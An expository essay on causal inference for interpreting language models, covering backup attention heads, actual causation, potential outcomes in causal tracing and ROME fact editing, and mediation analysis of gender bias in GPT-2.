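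Changing the rule for B to B = x produces overdetermination, where two causes act at once and each is sufficient. Both heads are then active on a clean prompt, and removing either one leaves the other active. The table gives the results of patching between a clean prompt (x = 1) and a corrupted one (x = 0).

| Patch | B is a backup | Both heads are active |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | No change, because B takes over | No change |
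| Noise B | No change | No change |
| Noise A and B | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Denoise A | Answer restored | Answer restored |
| Denoise B | No change, because B is silent in the clean run too | Answer restored |

Noising one head at a time identifies no heads in either model. Denoising identifies every head that was active in the clean run, but it misses the backup. It also cannot show that two active heads are redundant, because heads whose contributions simply add up would also each have an effect under denoising.

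Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine the two methods to sort connections into three types. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and what they call an ADDER gate sums them. On their account, a connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, one that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. In the language models they tested, the OR gates typically linked several backup paths for the same function. In the example with a backup, however, patching single heads would mark A as part of an OR gate and miss B. To find B, a researcher has to remove A first, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

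Automated searches can make a worse mistake by returning a perfectly faithful circuit that identifies the wrong cause. Some of them remove components one at a time and permanently discard any whose removal makes no difference. If such a search removes A first, B takes over, so the search discards A. It then tries removing B, but the answer disappears, so it keeps B. The resulting circuit gives the right answer every time, yet it omits the only head that was active in the original run. If the search tries B first, it keeps A instead.

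This problem is usually less severe in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups tend to restore less than was lost, so removing the main head still has a visible effect. Rushing and Nanda add that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that a search will usually include them in the circuit even if their measured effect is much reduced, though it may misjudge borderline heads. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated a clear case of overdetermination in a large language model, because contributions usually add together. The risk is greatest on narrow sets of prompts. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms could look interchangeable if every prompt is about countries.

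Lewis's later accounts correctly count head A as a cause of the answer, despite the backup head B. In a transformer, A's output goes into both the final sum and B's input. A researcher can delete it from the final sum while leaving it in B's input. B then stays inactive, and the model no longer produces the answer. The answer therefore depends on A's contribution to the sum, and that contribution depends on A, so a chain of dependence runs from A to the answer.

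The influence account gives the same verdict. If head A copies names and we change its output from "Mary" to "Anna", A is still active, B is still inactive, and the model answers "Anna". Neither account settles whether each head is a cause when both are active and each is sufficient for the answer. Lewis said he had no firm opinion about such cases.

### Holding the backup silent

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible for an output, or the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest that theories of actual causation may help. The best known, by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, uses a structural causal model to determine what caused what on a particular occasion. Under Halpern's 2015 version, A = 1 is an actual cause of O = 1 if three conditions hold.

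1. *Both things happened.* In the clean run, A was active and the model gave the answer.
2. *The output depends on A once we hold some set of other variables at their actual values.* The set may be empty. Here we choose B, which was actually silent. If we set A to 0 and keep B at 0, O becomes 0.
3. *No smaller part of the proposed cause would meet these conditions.* A is a single variable, so it has no smaller part. This condition excludes padded causes such as "A was active and the prompt contained a comma".

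A therefore caused the answer, and B's inactivity did not, because activating B leaves the answer unchanged whatever else we hold fixed. When both heads are active, holding B at its actual value of 1 guarantees the answer whether or not A is active, so A alone fails the second condition. B alone fails it for the same reason. The pair meets the condition, since removing both heads removes the answer, so Halpern counts each head as part of a cause.

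The second condition describes an experiment that researchers already run. McGrath and colleagues measured a component's direct effect by changing that component while keeping everything else at its original value, and path patching similarly freezes the other heads. The Halpern-Pearl definition thus gives researchers a reason to prefer direct effects to total effects when they want to know what caused a particular answer.

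Critics object that the definition leaves too much choice over what to hold fixed. The original 2001 version even allowed variables to be held at values they did not actually have. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003, restated here in terms of heads. Suppose the model gives the answer if heads A and B are both active, or if head C is active. In the actual run, A and C are active and B is inactive, so C produces the answer and A contributes nothing. But if we make B active and C inactive, the answer depends on A, so A counted as a cause under the 2001 definition. Halpern and Pearl tightened the rule in 2005, and the 2015 version allows variables to be held only at their actual values.

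We still have to choose which variables to hold fixed, and erasure shows why the choice matters. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later layer always subtracts exactly what the head added, for a total of 0. If we hold the later layer at −1 and remove the head, the total becomes −1. Under the definition, the head's activity therefore caused the total to be 0, even though the later layer cancels everything the head adds. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so when testing one of them we could hold fixed any of 2^143 sets of other heads.

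Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have proposed setting aside possibilities that are less normal than what actually happened. In a network, a natural standard would be to call a state abnormal if no prompt produces it. But that standard would also rule out the test that identified A as the cause, because no prompt that calls for the answer leaves both A and B inactive. Researchers who want to count the preempting head as a cause must therefore accept some unnatural states. They can make their choice of states less arbitrary by deciding what to hold fixed before they see the results, and by checking whether a later component was already cancelling the head's contribution.

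### Boulders and number lists

An example from the philosopher Ned Hall shows a problem with Lewis's chains of dependence. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder. If a chain of dependence is enough for causation, the boulder caused her to survive. Yet she would have survived without the boulder, so dependence is not transitive.

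The Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't rely on chains, and whether it gives this result depends on how finely we divide the events. If we use one variable each for the boulder's fall, the ducking and the hiker's survival, her survival doesn't depend on the fall, whatever we hold fixed. If we add a variable for whether the boulder reaches head height, we can hold it at its actual value and remove the fall. The hiker then sees nothing coming, doesn't duck and is killed, so the fall counts as a cause of her survival. Researchers similarly divide a network more finely when they move from whole layers to heads or neurons.

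Mueller takes from Halpern conditions under which dependence carries over from A through B to C. For each value of B, there must be a value of A that brings it about, and every path from A to C must pass through B. The boulder example fails the second condition, because the boulder has a path to the hiker's head that doesn't pass through her ducking. Most components of a transformer fail it too, since the residual stream carries information around them. The whole stream would meet the condition, but it is hard to interpret.

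Mueller concludes that we should by default read an edge in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins. This is sensible advice, although these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for dependence to carry over to later components. If they fail, dependence might not carry over, but it still could.

He illustrates the practical difficulty with Pythia 70M, a small open model that continues a numbered list with "4" after "3". Samuel Marks and colleagues had published a circuit for this behaviour, with learned features as its nodes. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit had no edges leading into it, because the search had looked for effects on the model's final prediction and had not considered purely local dependencies.

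Mueller ran the same method again, but measured effects on that feature's activation. He found features in the first layer that detect particular numbers. These feed into features in the next layer that detect sequences of numbers in any order, which feed into features for increasing sequences. A parallel path starts with features for commas in general and narrows to commas within lists of numbers. This is a much better explanation of how the model detects counting.

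The search also found features for numbers inside citations, probably because the sample text contained many citations. If researchers keep every local dependence, the circuit soon becomes too large to read, but if they keep only components that affect the output, they may be unable to explain how those components get their inputs. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependencies and using more varied text to filter out the incidental ones. The Pythia result is weaker evidence about transitivity itself, because the earlier features may have affected the prediction too little to pass the threshold.

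### Dependence and production

Hall's own response, published in 2004, was that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, in which one event brings about another through a connected series of events. If A produces B and B produces C, then A produces C, but the same need not hold for dependence.

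In the preemption case, Suzy's throw produced the bottle's breaking, although the breaking didn't depend on the throw. Dependence can also occur without production. Suppose a passer-by is about to catch Suzy's rock, and Billy trips him. The bottle would have survived if Billy had done nothing, so the breaking depends on the trip. But Billy never touched the rock or the bottle; he only prevented a catch that would have prevented the breaking.

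The indirect-object circuit contains similar cases. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, which looks like production. The S-inhibition heads do what Billy did to the passer-by. They steer the name movers away from copying "John", which would have competed with "Mary". The model's preference for "Mary" depends on these heads, but they don't supply the name. A backup that is silent in a given run doesn't produce the answer, and the answer doesn't depend on it either.

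A circuit diagram of all these heads mostly shows dependence, because researchers decide what to include by patching, although its boxes and arrows make it easy to read the whole diagram as showing production. Some of that dependence exists only after researchers have removed something else, so the diagram combines results from several altered networks rather than recording a single run. A backup head's place in the diagram may support the claim that it is part of the mechanism, but it is not evidence that the head caused a particular answer.

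The direct effect on the logits is the closest thing to a measure of production. McGrath and colleagues show that once the normalising factor is fixed, a logit is the sum of what each component contributes. A researcher can therefore see which heads contributed to the score for "Mary" in a single run, without asking what would have happened otherwise. This works only for the last step, and it doesn't show whether one contribution was a response to another. Earlier heads act largely by changing where later heads attend, and that effect can't be divided among them with a similar sum.

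Some philosophers have tried to define production more generally as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as energy, from cause to effect. Mueller asks what that quantity might be in a transformer but offers no answer. Without one, the arrows between earlier heads are evidence of dependence, and we would need to explain what those heads pass on before calling the arrows production.

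## Factual recall and the potential-outcomes framework

Medical researchers can show that a drug works without knowing how it works. They rely on the potential-outcomes framework, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to other kinds of study in the 1970s. It defines a cause's effect by comparing outcomes and requires no account of how the cause produces them. A well-known study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, measured effects of this kind. Later attempts to use such measurements to change what a model recalls illustrate what one can and can't do without knowing the mechanism.

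### Rubin's framework

A unit is whatever receives a treatment, such as a patient on a given day. Let A be 1 if the patient gets a drug and 0 if she gets a placebo. Patient i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1), what would happen to her with the drug, and Y_i(0), what would happen with the placebo. The effect of the drug on her is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all patients.

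A patient can't take both the drug and the placebo at the same time, so we see only one of her two outcomes. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as a missing-data problem, since every unit is missing at least one outcome.

Rubin's framework usually comes with two further assumptions.

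- *No interference.* One unit's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment other units get. Vaccines violate this, because my risk of infection depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated.
- *No hidden versions of the treatment.* Everyone with A = 1 gets the same thing. "The effect of obesity on heart disease" violates this, because people can become obese, or stop being obese, in many ways that affect the heart differently.

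Even with these assumptions, comparing people who chose a treatment with people who didn't can mislead. Motivated people may be more likely to join a job-training scheme and more likely to find work without it. Randomisation solves this by making A independent of the potential outcomes, so that

E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)].

The first step holds because a treated person's observed outcome is her outcome under treatment, and the second because a coin flip decided who was treated. The same reasoning gives E[Y(0)] for the untreated group, and subtracting it from E[Y(1)] gives the average effect. The derivation doesn't depend on what the treatment does inside the unit, so a randomised trial can establish an effect without revealing anything about its mechanism.

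The trial also can't show how the drug affects each patient. If half the patients in each group recover, the drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The expected results are the same in both cases, however many patients take part.

Holland's slogan was "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. For Holland, "she did well in the exam because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, but "she did well because she is a woman" is not, since being a woman is an attribute of the unit, not a treatment she could have received or not. The rule also conflicts with the common view that the Moon causes the tides, since nobody can move the Moon. Interventionists can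 accept that view, because Woodward doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention.

The rule suits circuit research well because an experimenter can set any activation to any value. But some natural explanations of a model's behaviour don't satisfy it. One example is "The model answered 'Seattle' because the Space Needle is famous." This explanation cites an attribute of the prompt's subject, and an experimenter can't change how famous the Space Needle is while keeping the prompt the same, short of retraining the model on different text.

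### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, is a larger relative of the model with the indirect-object circuit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studies which of its internal states matter when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The method, causal tracing, is the form of denoising that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

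1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the embeddings' own standard deviation, and the model will usually lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved state at one token and one layer, and let the later computation proceed from there.
4. Subtract the probability of "Seattle" in the second run from its probability in the third.

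Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. This effect in the middle layers, several words before the answer, was a new finding. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

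Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the feed-forward layers and the attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions only 1.6.

In a further test, they restored a state at the subject's last token while freezing the feed-forward layers at that position at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring those in higher layers still worked about as well as before. So the early states seem to help only through the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. This test goes beyond a plain comparison of outcomes because it tests a claim about the route an effect takes.

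Meng and colleagues used these results to propose a mechanism in which feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output memorised facts about it, and attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle feed-forward layers.

The basic experiment, without the proposed mechanism, fits Rubin's framework closely.

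| In the framework | In a drug trial | In causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient on a given day | A prompt with one draw of noise |
| Treatment | The drug | Restoring one saved state |
| Control | The placebo | Leaving that state noisy |
| Outcome | Recovery | Probability of the correct answer |
| Individual effect | Never observed | The difference between two runs |
| Average effect | Estimated by comparing groups | The mean difference over 1,000 facts |

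Prompts don't interfere with each other, because patching one run leaves the weights unchanged and so can't affect the next run. The no-interference assumption would fail if we treated heads as the units, since a backup head's output depends on what the experimenter does to other heads.

Hidden versions of the treatment are a more serious risk. Restoring a saved state is precisely defined, but "removing a head" is as vague a treatment as obesity, because it could mean several kinds of ablation with different effects.

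### When both outcomes can be seen

The fundamental problem of causal inference hardly arises for a network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch and see both potential outcomes for the same unit. Holland pointed out that we can measure an individual effect by applying first one treatment and then the other, provided that the response doesn't depend on when we apply a treatment and that the first one leaves no lasting trace. Both conditions are doubtful for patients but hold almost perfectly for a network with fixed weights, as long as the experimenter uses the same noise in both runs.

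The average of 8.7 points therefore summarizes 1,000 measured differences. In a drug trial, researchers report averages because they can't observe individual effects. Researchers who study networks choose to average, which may discard useful information.

For example, researchers could take the prompts a model answers wrongly without a patch and count how many it answers correctly with one. Wang, Richardson and Robins discuss the same quantity for people, the proportion who would act with treatment among those who would not act without it. Even a perfect randomised experiment can't identify this proportion, because it depends on the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes, and nobody can observe both in the same person.

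So a patch can support the claim that a component caused one particular output, while a drug trial can rarely support such a claim about a single patient. The patch can't support a claim about prompts that the experimenter didn't run. The 1,000 facts are a sample, and generalizing from them to other facts carries the usual risks of sampling.

### Can we check what a network would have done?

Joshi and colleagues are much less optimistic. They argue that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They base this argument on Pearl's ladder, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests.

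- *Association.* Do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse? If so, information about refusal is present in them, but the model may not use it.
- *Intervention.* Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, though other parts of the model may affect it too.
- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt, the model gave in to a harmful request. What change to its activations would have made it refuse?

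An example that Wang, Richardson and Robins take from an earlier textbook shows why the last two questions can have different answers. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, which side people guess makes no difference. But if we hold fixed how the coin landed on this flip, guessing tails would have won you the $10,000.

Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. We infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with the background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking what the model would have output if its layer 5 activation had been the one it has on "The Colosseum is in". They say that activation patching carries out only the second step, because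 the other two require a structural causal model (a set of equations that give each variable as a function of others).

This seems wrong for raw activations, because the prompt and the weights together determine every activation, leaving no hidden background conditions to infer. If words are sampled from the model's probabilities, the experimenter can record the random seed. The network's code serves as the set of equations. We can find out what the model would have output with the Colosseum activation in layer 5 by inserting it there and running the rest of the network.

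The previous section's problem with backup heads doesn't change this. When an experimenter patches one head, she can let the other heads respond or hold them at their original values. Each option addresses a different counterfactual question. She can run both experiments, but she has to say which question she is asking.

Counterfactuals about human concepts are harder to test. Suppose we ask what the model would have output if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. Patching in the Colosseum activation probably changes more than the city, since the Colosseum is also ancient, made of stone and an arena. To change only the location, we need to know how the activations represent it, and several ways of dividing them into concepts may fit the evidence equally well. We could then carry out a patch exactly and still not know which counterfactual it tested.

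Joshi and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether they mean counterfactuals about activations or about concepts. They distinguish raw activations from representations, which a researcher obtains by re-describing the activations in a way that may make their structure easier to see, and their definition of a counterfactual covers both. The Eiffel Tower example concerns a raw activation, but most of the paper is about how to recover concepts, and "controlled supervision" is most naturally read as a remedy for not knowing which concept has changed. Their open questions also include when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Their conclusion is too strong for activations, though it is convincing for concepts.

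This affects how we should read the survey by Joshi and colleagues. They used language models, with some human checking, to sort 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Because of how the sorting was done, the figure is only a rough guide. One common pattern was describing patching results in words that they classed as counterfactual, such as "encodes" or "the circuit". If a second run is good evidence about a particular output, some of these claims may be better supported than they suggest. But "the circuit" implies that there is only one, and rerunning the same patch can't rule out others. In an appendix, they attribute this problem to evidence that doesn't exclude alternatives, not to a missing rung of the ladder.

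### Where to edit a fact

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should also help show where to change it. Meng and colleagues tested their proposed mechanism by editing facts with a method called ROME. The final matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a kind of lookup table, where the key k is the pattern of neurons that a subject activates and the value v is the vector added in response, so that Wk ≈ v.

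To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they computed its key k\*, searched for a value v\* that made the model answer "Paris", and replaced W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Here C is a matrix recording which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, and the vector Λ is chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. Ŵ changes the layer's outputs for other keys less than any other matrix that stores the new fact, in the least-squares sense.

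On a standard test that asks questions about facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% afterwards. This alone is weak evidence about where facts are stored, because fine-tuning a single layer did almost as well, at 99.6%.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the link between tracing and editing for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME at nine different layers to replace the fact with a false one, and measured the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

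Stronger tracing effects generally did not predict more successful edits in GPT-J, although they should if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

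ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the edits that failed at the last layer. The experiment is better evidence that editing works at almost any layer than that tracing points to the wrong one. Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success, so the lack of correlation isn't specific to ROME.

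The conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable would explain part of this, but edits also worked in layers well outside the middle, plausibly because all layers write to the same residual stream. An edit could then work by adding a strong enough signal for "Paris" before later attention heads copy it, without removing "Seattle" from wherever it is stored.

Someone who follows Rubin strictly would not have expected the two experiments to agree, because they have different treatments and different outcomes. Tracing restores an activation in a noisy run and measures how far the true answer recovers, while editing changes the weights and measures how much more likely a false answer becomes on a clean prompt. We can't infer the effect of one treatment from the effect of the other without adding assumptions about what connects them.

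Hase and colleagues tested this explanation by making the treatments and outcomes in editing more like those in tracing. In one variant, they edited the weights so that the model would give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better, so tracing was not a useful guide to editing.

Editing weights also breaks the assumption of no interference. All prompts share the same weights, so an edit to a fact about Paris can change the model's output about Marseille. Researchers therefore check whether an edit has changed outputs about similar subjects. The assumption is safe for patches because a patch lasts for only one run. This difference is another reason not to expect results about patches to carry over to edits.

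*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing can give different layers for the same fact when the wording changes. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing gave layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". These are a few examples and not a systematic test, but they count against the claim that the model keeps the fact in layer 16. They are compatible with the claim that restoring an activation has an effect, since each wording is a separate unit and may have a different effect.

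*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the strength of causal traces and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traces had weakened. Three ways of locating recall agreed closely in both models, so a fault specific to causal tracing doesn't explain the weak correlation in Dream. These figures compare profiles across layers, not individual facts, so the 0.98 doesn't contradict what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J.

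The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also unsafe. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a way to find the best possible edit at a given place in a model, and gives a case where such edits seem to be strong evidence that a place is responsible for a behaviour when it clearly isn't. Some researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) presents a new editing method and, for each model, applies it to the six consecutive layers with the largest total traced effect. These layers may well work, but the evidence from GPT-J suggests that many other choices would too.

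### Do we need the mechanism?

Rubin defended his approach by arguing that researchers should start with what they can estimate from the data with the fewest assumptions. A proposed mechanism can turn out to be false while the effect it was meant to explain remains. Even if Meng and colleagues are wrong about how GPT-2 XL stores facts, restoring the layer 15 state still recovers 8.7 points on their prompts. Similarly, lemon juice worked against scurvy when the Royal Navy began issuing it in 1795, although nobody identified vitamin C until around 1930.

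Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, explain that structural equations describe a system as a series of local mechanisms, and that under common assumptions this approach is formally equivalent to the potential-outcomes framework. The two approaches therefore share a definition of an effect, and the disagreement is over how much a researcher should have to describe before claiming one.

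The statistician Andrew Gelman took Rubin's course in 1985 and was impressed that a randomised experiment could measure an effect without specifying a mechanism. But by 2025 he thought that such an effect is rarely useful by itself. He still accepts Rubin's technical point, but gives four reasons for wanting more than a measured effect.

- Most effects are small, so data without a model seldom measure them precisely.
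- Researchers nearly always want to apply a result beyond the sample they studied.
- Effects vary, and the variation matters.
- Even after a clear result from an experiment that ignores mechanism, researchers will want to know how the effect comes about before they go further.

The first reason barely applies to networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt and measure even a small effect almost exactly. The next two apply fully. The traced layer for the Eiffel Tower changed with the wording, and tracing and editing matched closely in one diffusion model but only loosely in the other. An average effect over 1,000 prompts doesn't help us predict either result.

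The navy ran into the same difficulty when it replaced lemons with limes in the 1860s, on the theory that acid prevented scurvy. The limes contained much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. Rubin could fairly reply that the navy's mistake was to trust a false theory of the mechanism, and that a trial of lime juice would have exposed the mistake. Gelman could reply that nobody runs a new trial for every change, so people will always rely on some idea of the mechanism and should try to get it right.

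Rubin's reply is stronger for neural networks than for navies, because running trials on a network takes little effort. A researcher who wants to know where to edit a fact can skip tracing and try the edit at every layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* recommends much the same, measuring editing performance directly instead of relying on tracing alone. The results are reliable for the model and facts tested, but the researcher has to repeat the trials for the next model, and they don't explain why edits work in layers of Dream where they fail in LLaDA.

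## Gender bias, mediation and the need for structure

Knowing that an attention head affects a model's answer doesn't show how much of the answer it accounts for. Mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to divide an effect among the routes it takes, is one way to measure this. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They changed "she" to "he" in sentences about people with different occupations and measured how much of the change in the model's output passed through each head. Calculating this share takes only a few runs of the network, but interpreting it is harder and raises the question of whether a list of outcomes can support causal claims without underlying equations.

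### Four runs and three effects

Y measures how strongly a model prefers to continue the prompt "The nurse examined the farmer because she" with "was caring" over "was in pain". If the model associates nursing with women, it will tend to treat "she" as the nurse and "he" as the farmer, so Y will be higher with "she". The prompt with "she" is a, and the prompt with "he" is a′. The head being studied is a mediator, a variable through which part of a cause's effect passes, and its outputs on the two prompts are M(a) and M(a′). We can then write nested outcomes such as Y(a, M(a′)), the score when the model reads "she" but the head has the output it would have had with "he".

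Suppose the four possible runs give these scores.

| Prompt | Head's output comes from | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | "she" | Y(a) | 4 |
| "he" | "he" | Y(a′) | 0 |
| "he" | "she" | Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 |
| "she" | "he" | Y(a, M(a′)) | 3.5 |

The total effect of the pronoun is Y(a) − Y(a′) = 4. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divide it into three parts.

- The pure indirect effect is what happens if only the head changes: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 1.
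- The pure direct effect is what happens if everything except the head changes: Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 3.5.
- The interaction effect is Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 4 − 1 − 3.5 + 0 = −0.5.

When we add the three expressions, both nested outcomes cancel, and so do two of the three Y(a′) terms, which leaves Y(a) − Y(a′). So the total effect always equals the pure indirect effect plus the pure direct effect plus the interaction. Here the sum is 1 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 4.

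Denoising the head measures the pure indirect effect, which is 1. Noising it measures Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 0.5, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this second quantity the natural indirect effect, following a common convention in epidemiology, although Pearl originally gave that name to the first. The head carries a quarter of the pronoun's effect by the first measure and an eighth by the second. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the head contributes less when the rest of the model has also read "she".

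Interactions arise whenever later computation does something other than add its inputs. If the output changes only when both the head and the rest of the network are changed, the whole effect is interaction. If changing either is enough, each has a pure effect of 1, the total effect is also 1, and the interaction is −1. An interaction can also reverse an effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

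The division into direct and indirect effects also assumes that the ordinary run, Y(a), is the same as Y(a, M(a)), a run in which we overwrite the head with the output it already had. We need this assumption, which statisticians call composition, to say that noising changes only the head. It is true of a head in a network, but it can fail when researchers describe a network in simpler terms.

### Combining outcomes from different worlds

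Mediation analysis is controversial in medicine because nobody can observe the nested outcomes. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) discusses a vaccine that in rare cases causes myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Infection can cause myocarditis too, so the vaccine may prevent some cases by preventing infection. To separate the two routes, we would have to know whether a vaccinated woman would have developed myocarditis if her infection status had been what it would have been without the vaccine. That combines her outcome with the vaccine and her infection status without it.

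Researchers can still estimate the average of such outcomes if they make enough assumptions. The most contested one is that among people with the same background characteristics X, the outcome Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′), the mediator's value under the other treatment. Together with more ordinary assumptions, such as no unmeasured common causes, this gives

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_x Σ_m E[Y | a, m, x] P(m | a′, x) P(x).

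In words, we take the average outcome of people who received treatment a and had mediator value m, and weight it by how common that value is among similar people who received a′. No experiment can test the independence assumption, because nobody is both vaccinated and unvaccinated. Pearl's structural models imply it if their error terms are independent. The epidemiologist James Robins developed a model that doesn't imply it, because the model restricts only quantities within a single world.

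Some statisticians avoid the problem by defining a different effect. One approach, the interventional effect, gives each person a random draw from the mediator values that occur under the other treatment, instead of the value that person would have had under it. This requires no cross-world assumption, but Nabi and Benkeser warn that the effect doesn't necessarily describe how the treatment works. Another approach splits the treatment into components that act by different routes, such as the ingredients of a vaccine that produce immunity and those that produce side effects. This approach is only as convincing as the claim that the treatment can be split that way.

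Nabi and Benkeser propose a third approach, which supposes that each person has a trait, fixed before treatment, that reveals whether she would be infected without the vaccine. The nested outcome would then reduce to an ordinary one, because we could infer that infection status from the trait and ask what would happen if she were vaccinated and had that status. They don't claim that such traits are common.

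In a neural network, patching in a saved activation makes the independence assumption unnecessary. M(a′) is a known vector and Y(a, M(a′)) is the result of a run that anyone can repeat, so nothing has to be estimated from other prompts. Researchers still have to choose which effect to measure. Patching from the matching "he" prompt measures a natural effect, while patching from randomly chosen prompts measures something closer to an interventional effect, and the two can differ.

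### How often interactions matter

Vig and colleagues found that the pure and natural indirect effects were about equal across GPT-2's heads, and their framework assumes no interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain why this worked. Let δ_M be the change in the head's output when the prompt changes, and δ_B the change in everything that goes around the head through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Then

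INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ measures how sharply the later computation curves, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the prompt change doesn't affect the head, if it affects nothing else, or if the later computation is linear over that range. Swapping one pronoun should move the activations only a little, which keeps the interaction small.

They then compared the ranking of attention heads by natural indirect effect with the ranking by pure indirect effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

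| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, singular and plural subjects | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
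| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two results for the indirect-object task come from the same model, and only the corrupted prompts differ. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore not a fixed property of a circuit.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. That explanation fits most of the table, but similar wording is only a rough guide. The year prompts differ in just two digits, yet the rankings agree no better than when every name changes. The formula involves distances between activations and the curvature of the computation that follows, and we can't determine either from the prompts alone.

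The rank correlation of 0.603 for gender bias can be consistent with the finding that the two effects are about equal. A rank correlation gives every head the same weight, and when most heads have effects close to zero, tiny interactions are enough to reorder them. Ignoring interactions may then matter little for finding the few largest effects, but it could matter more for choosing a circuit from the whole ranking.

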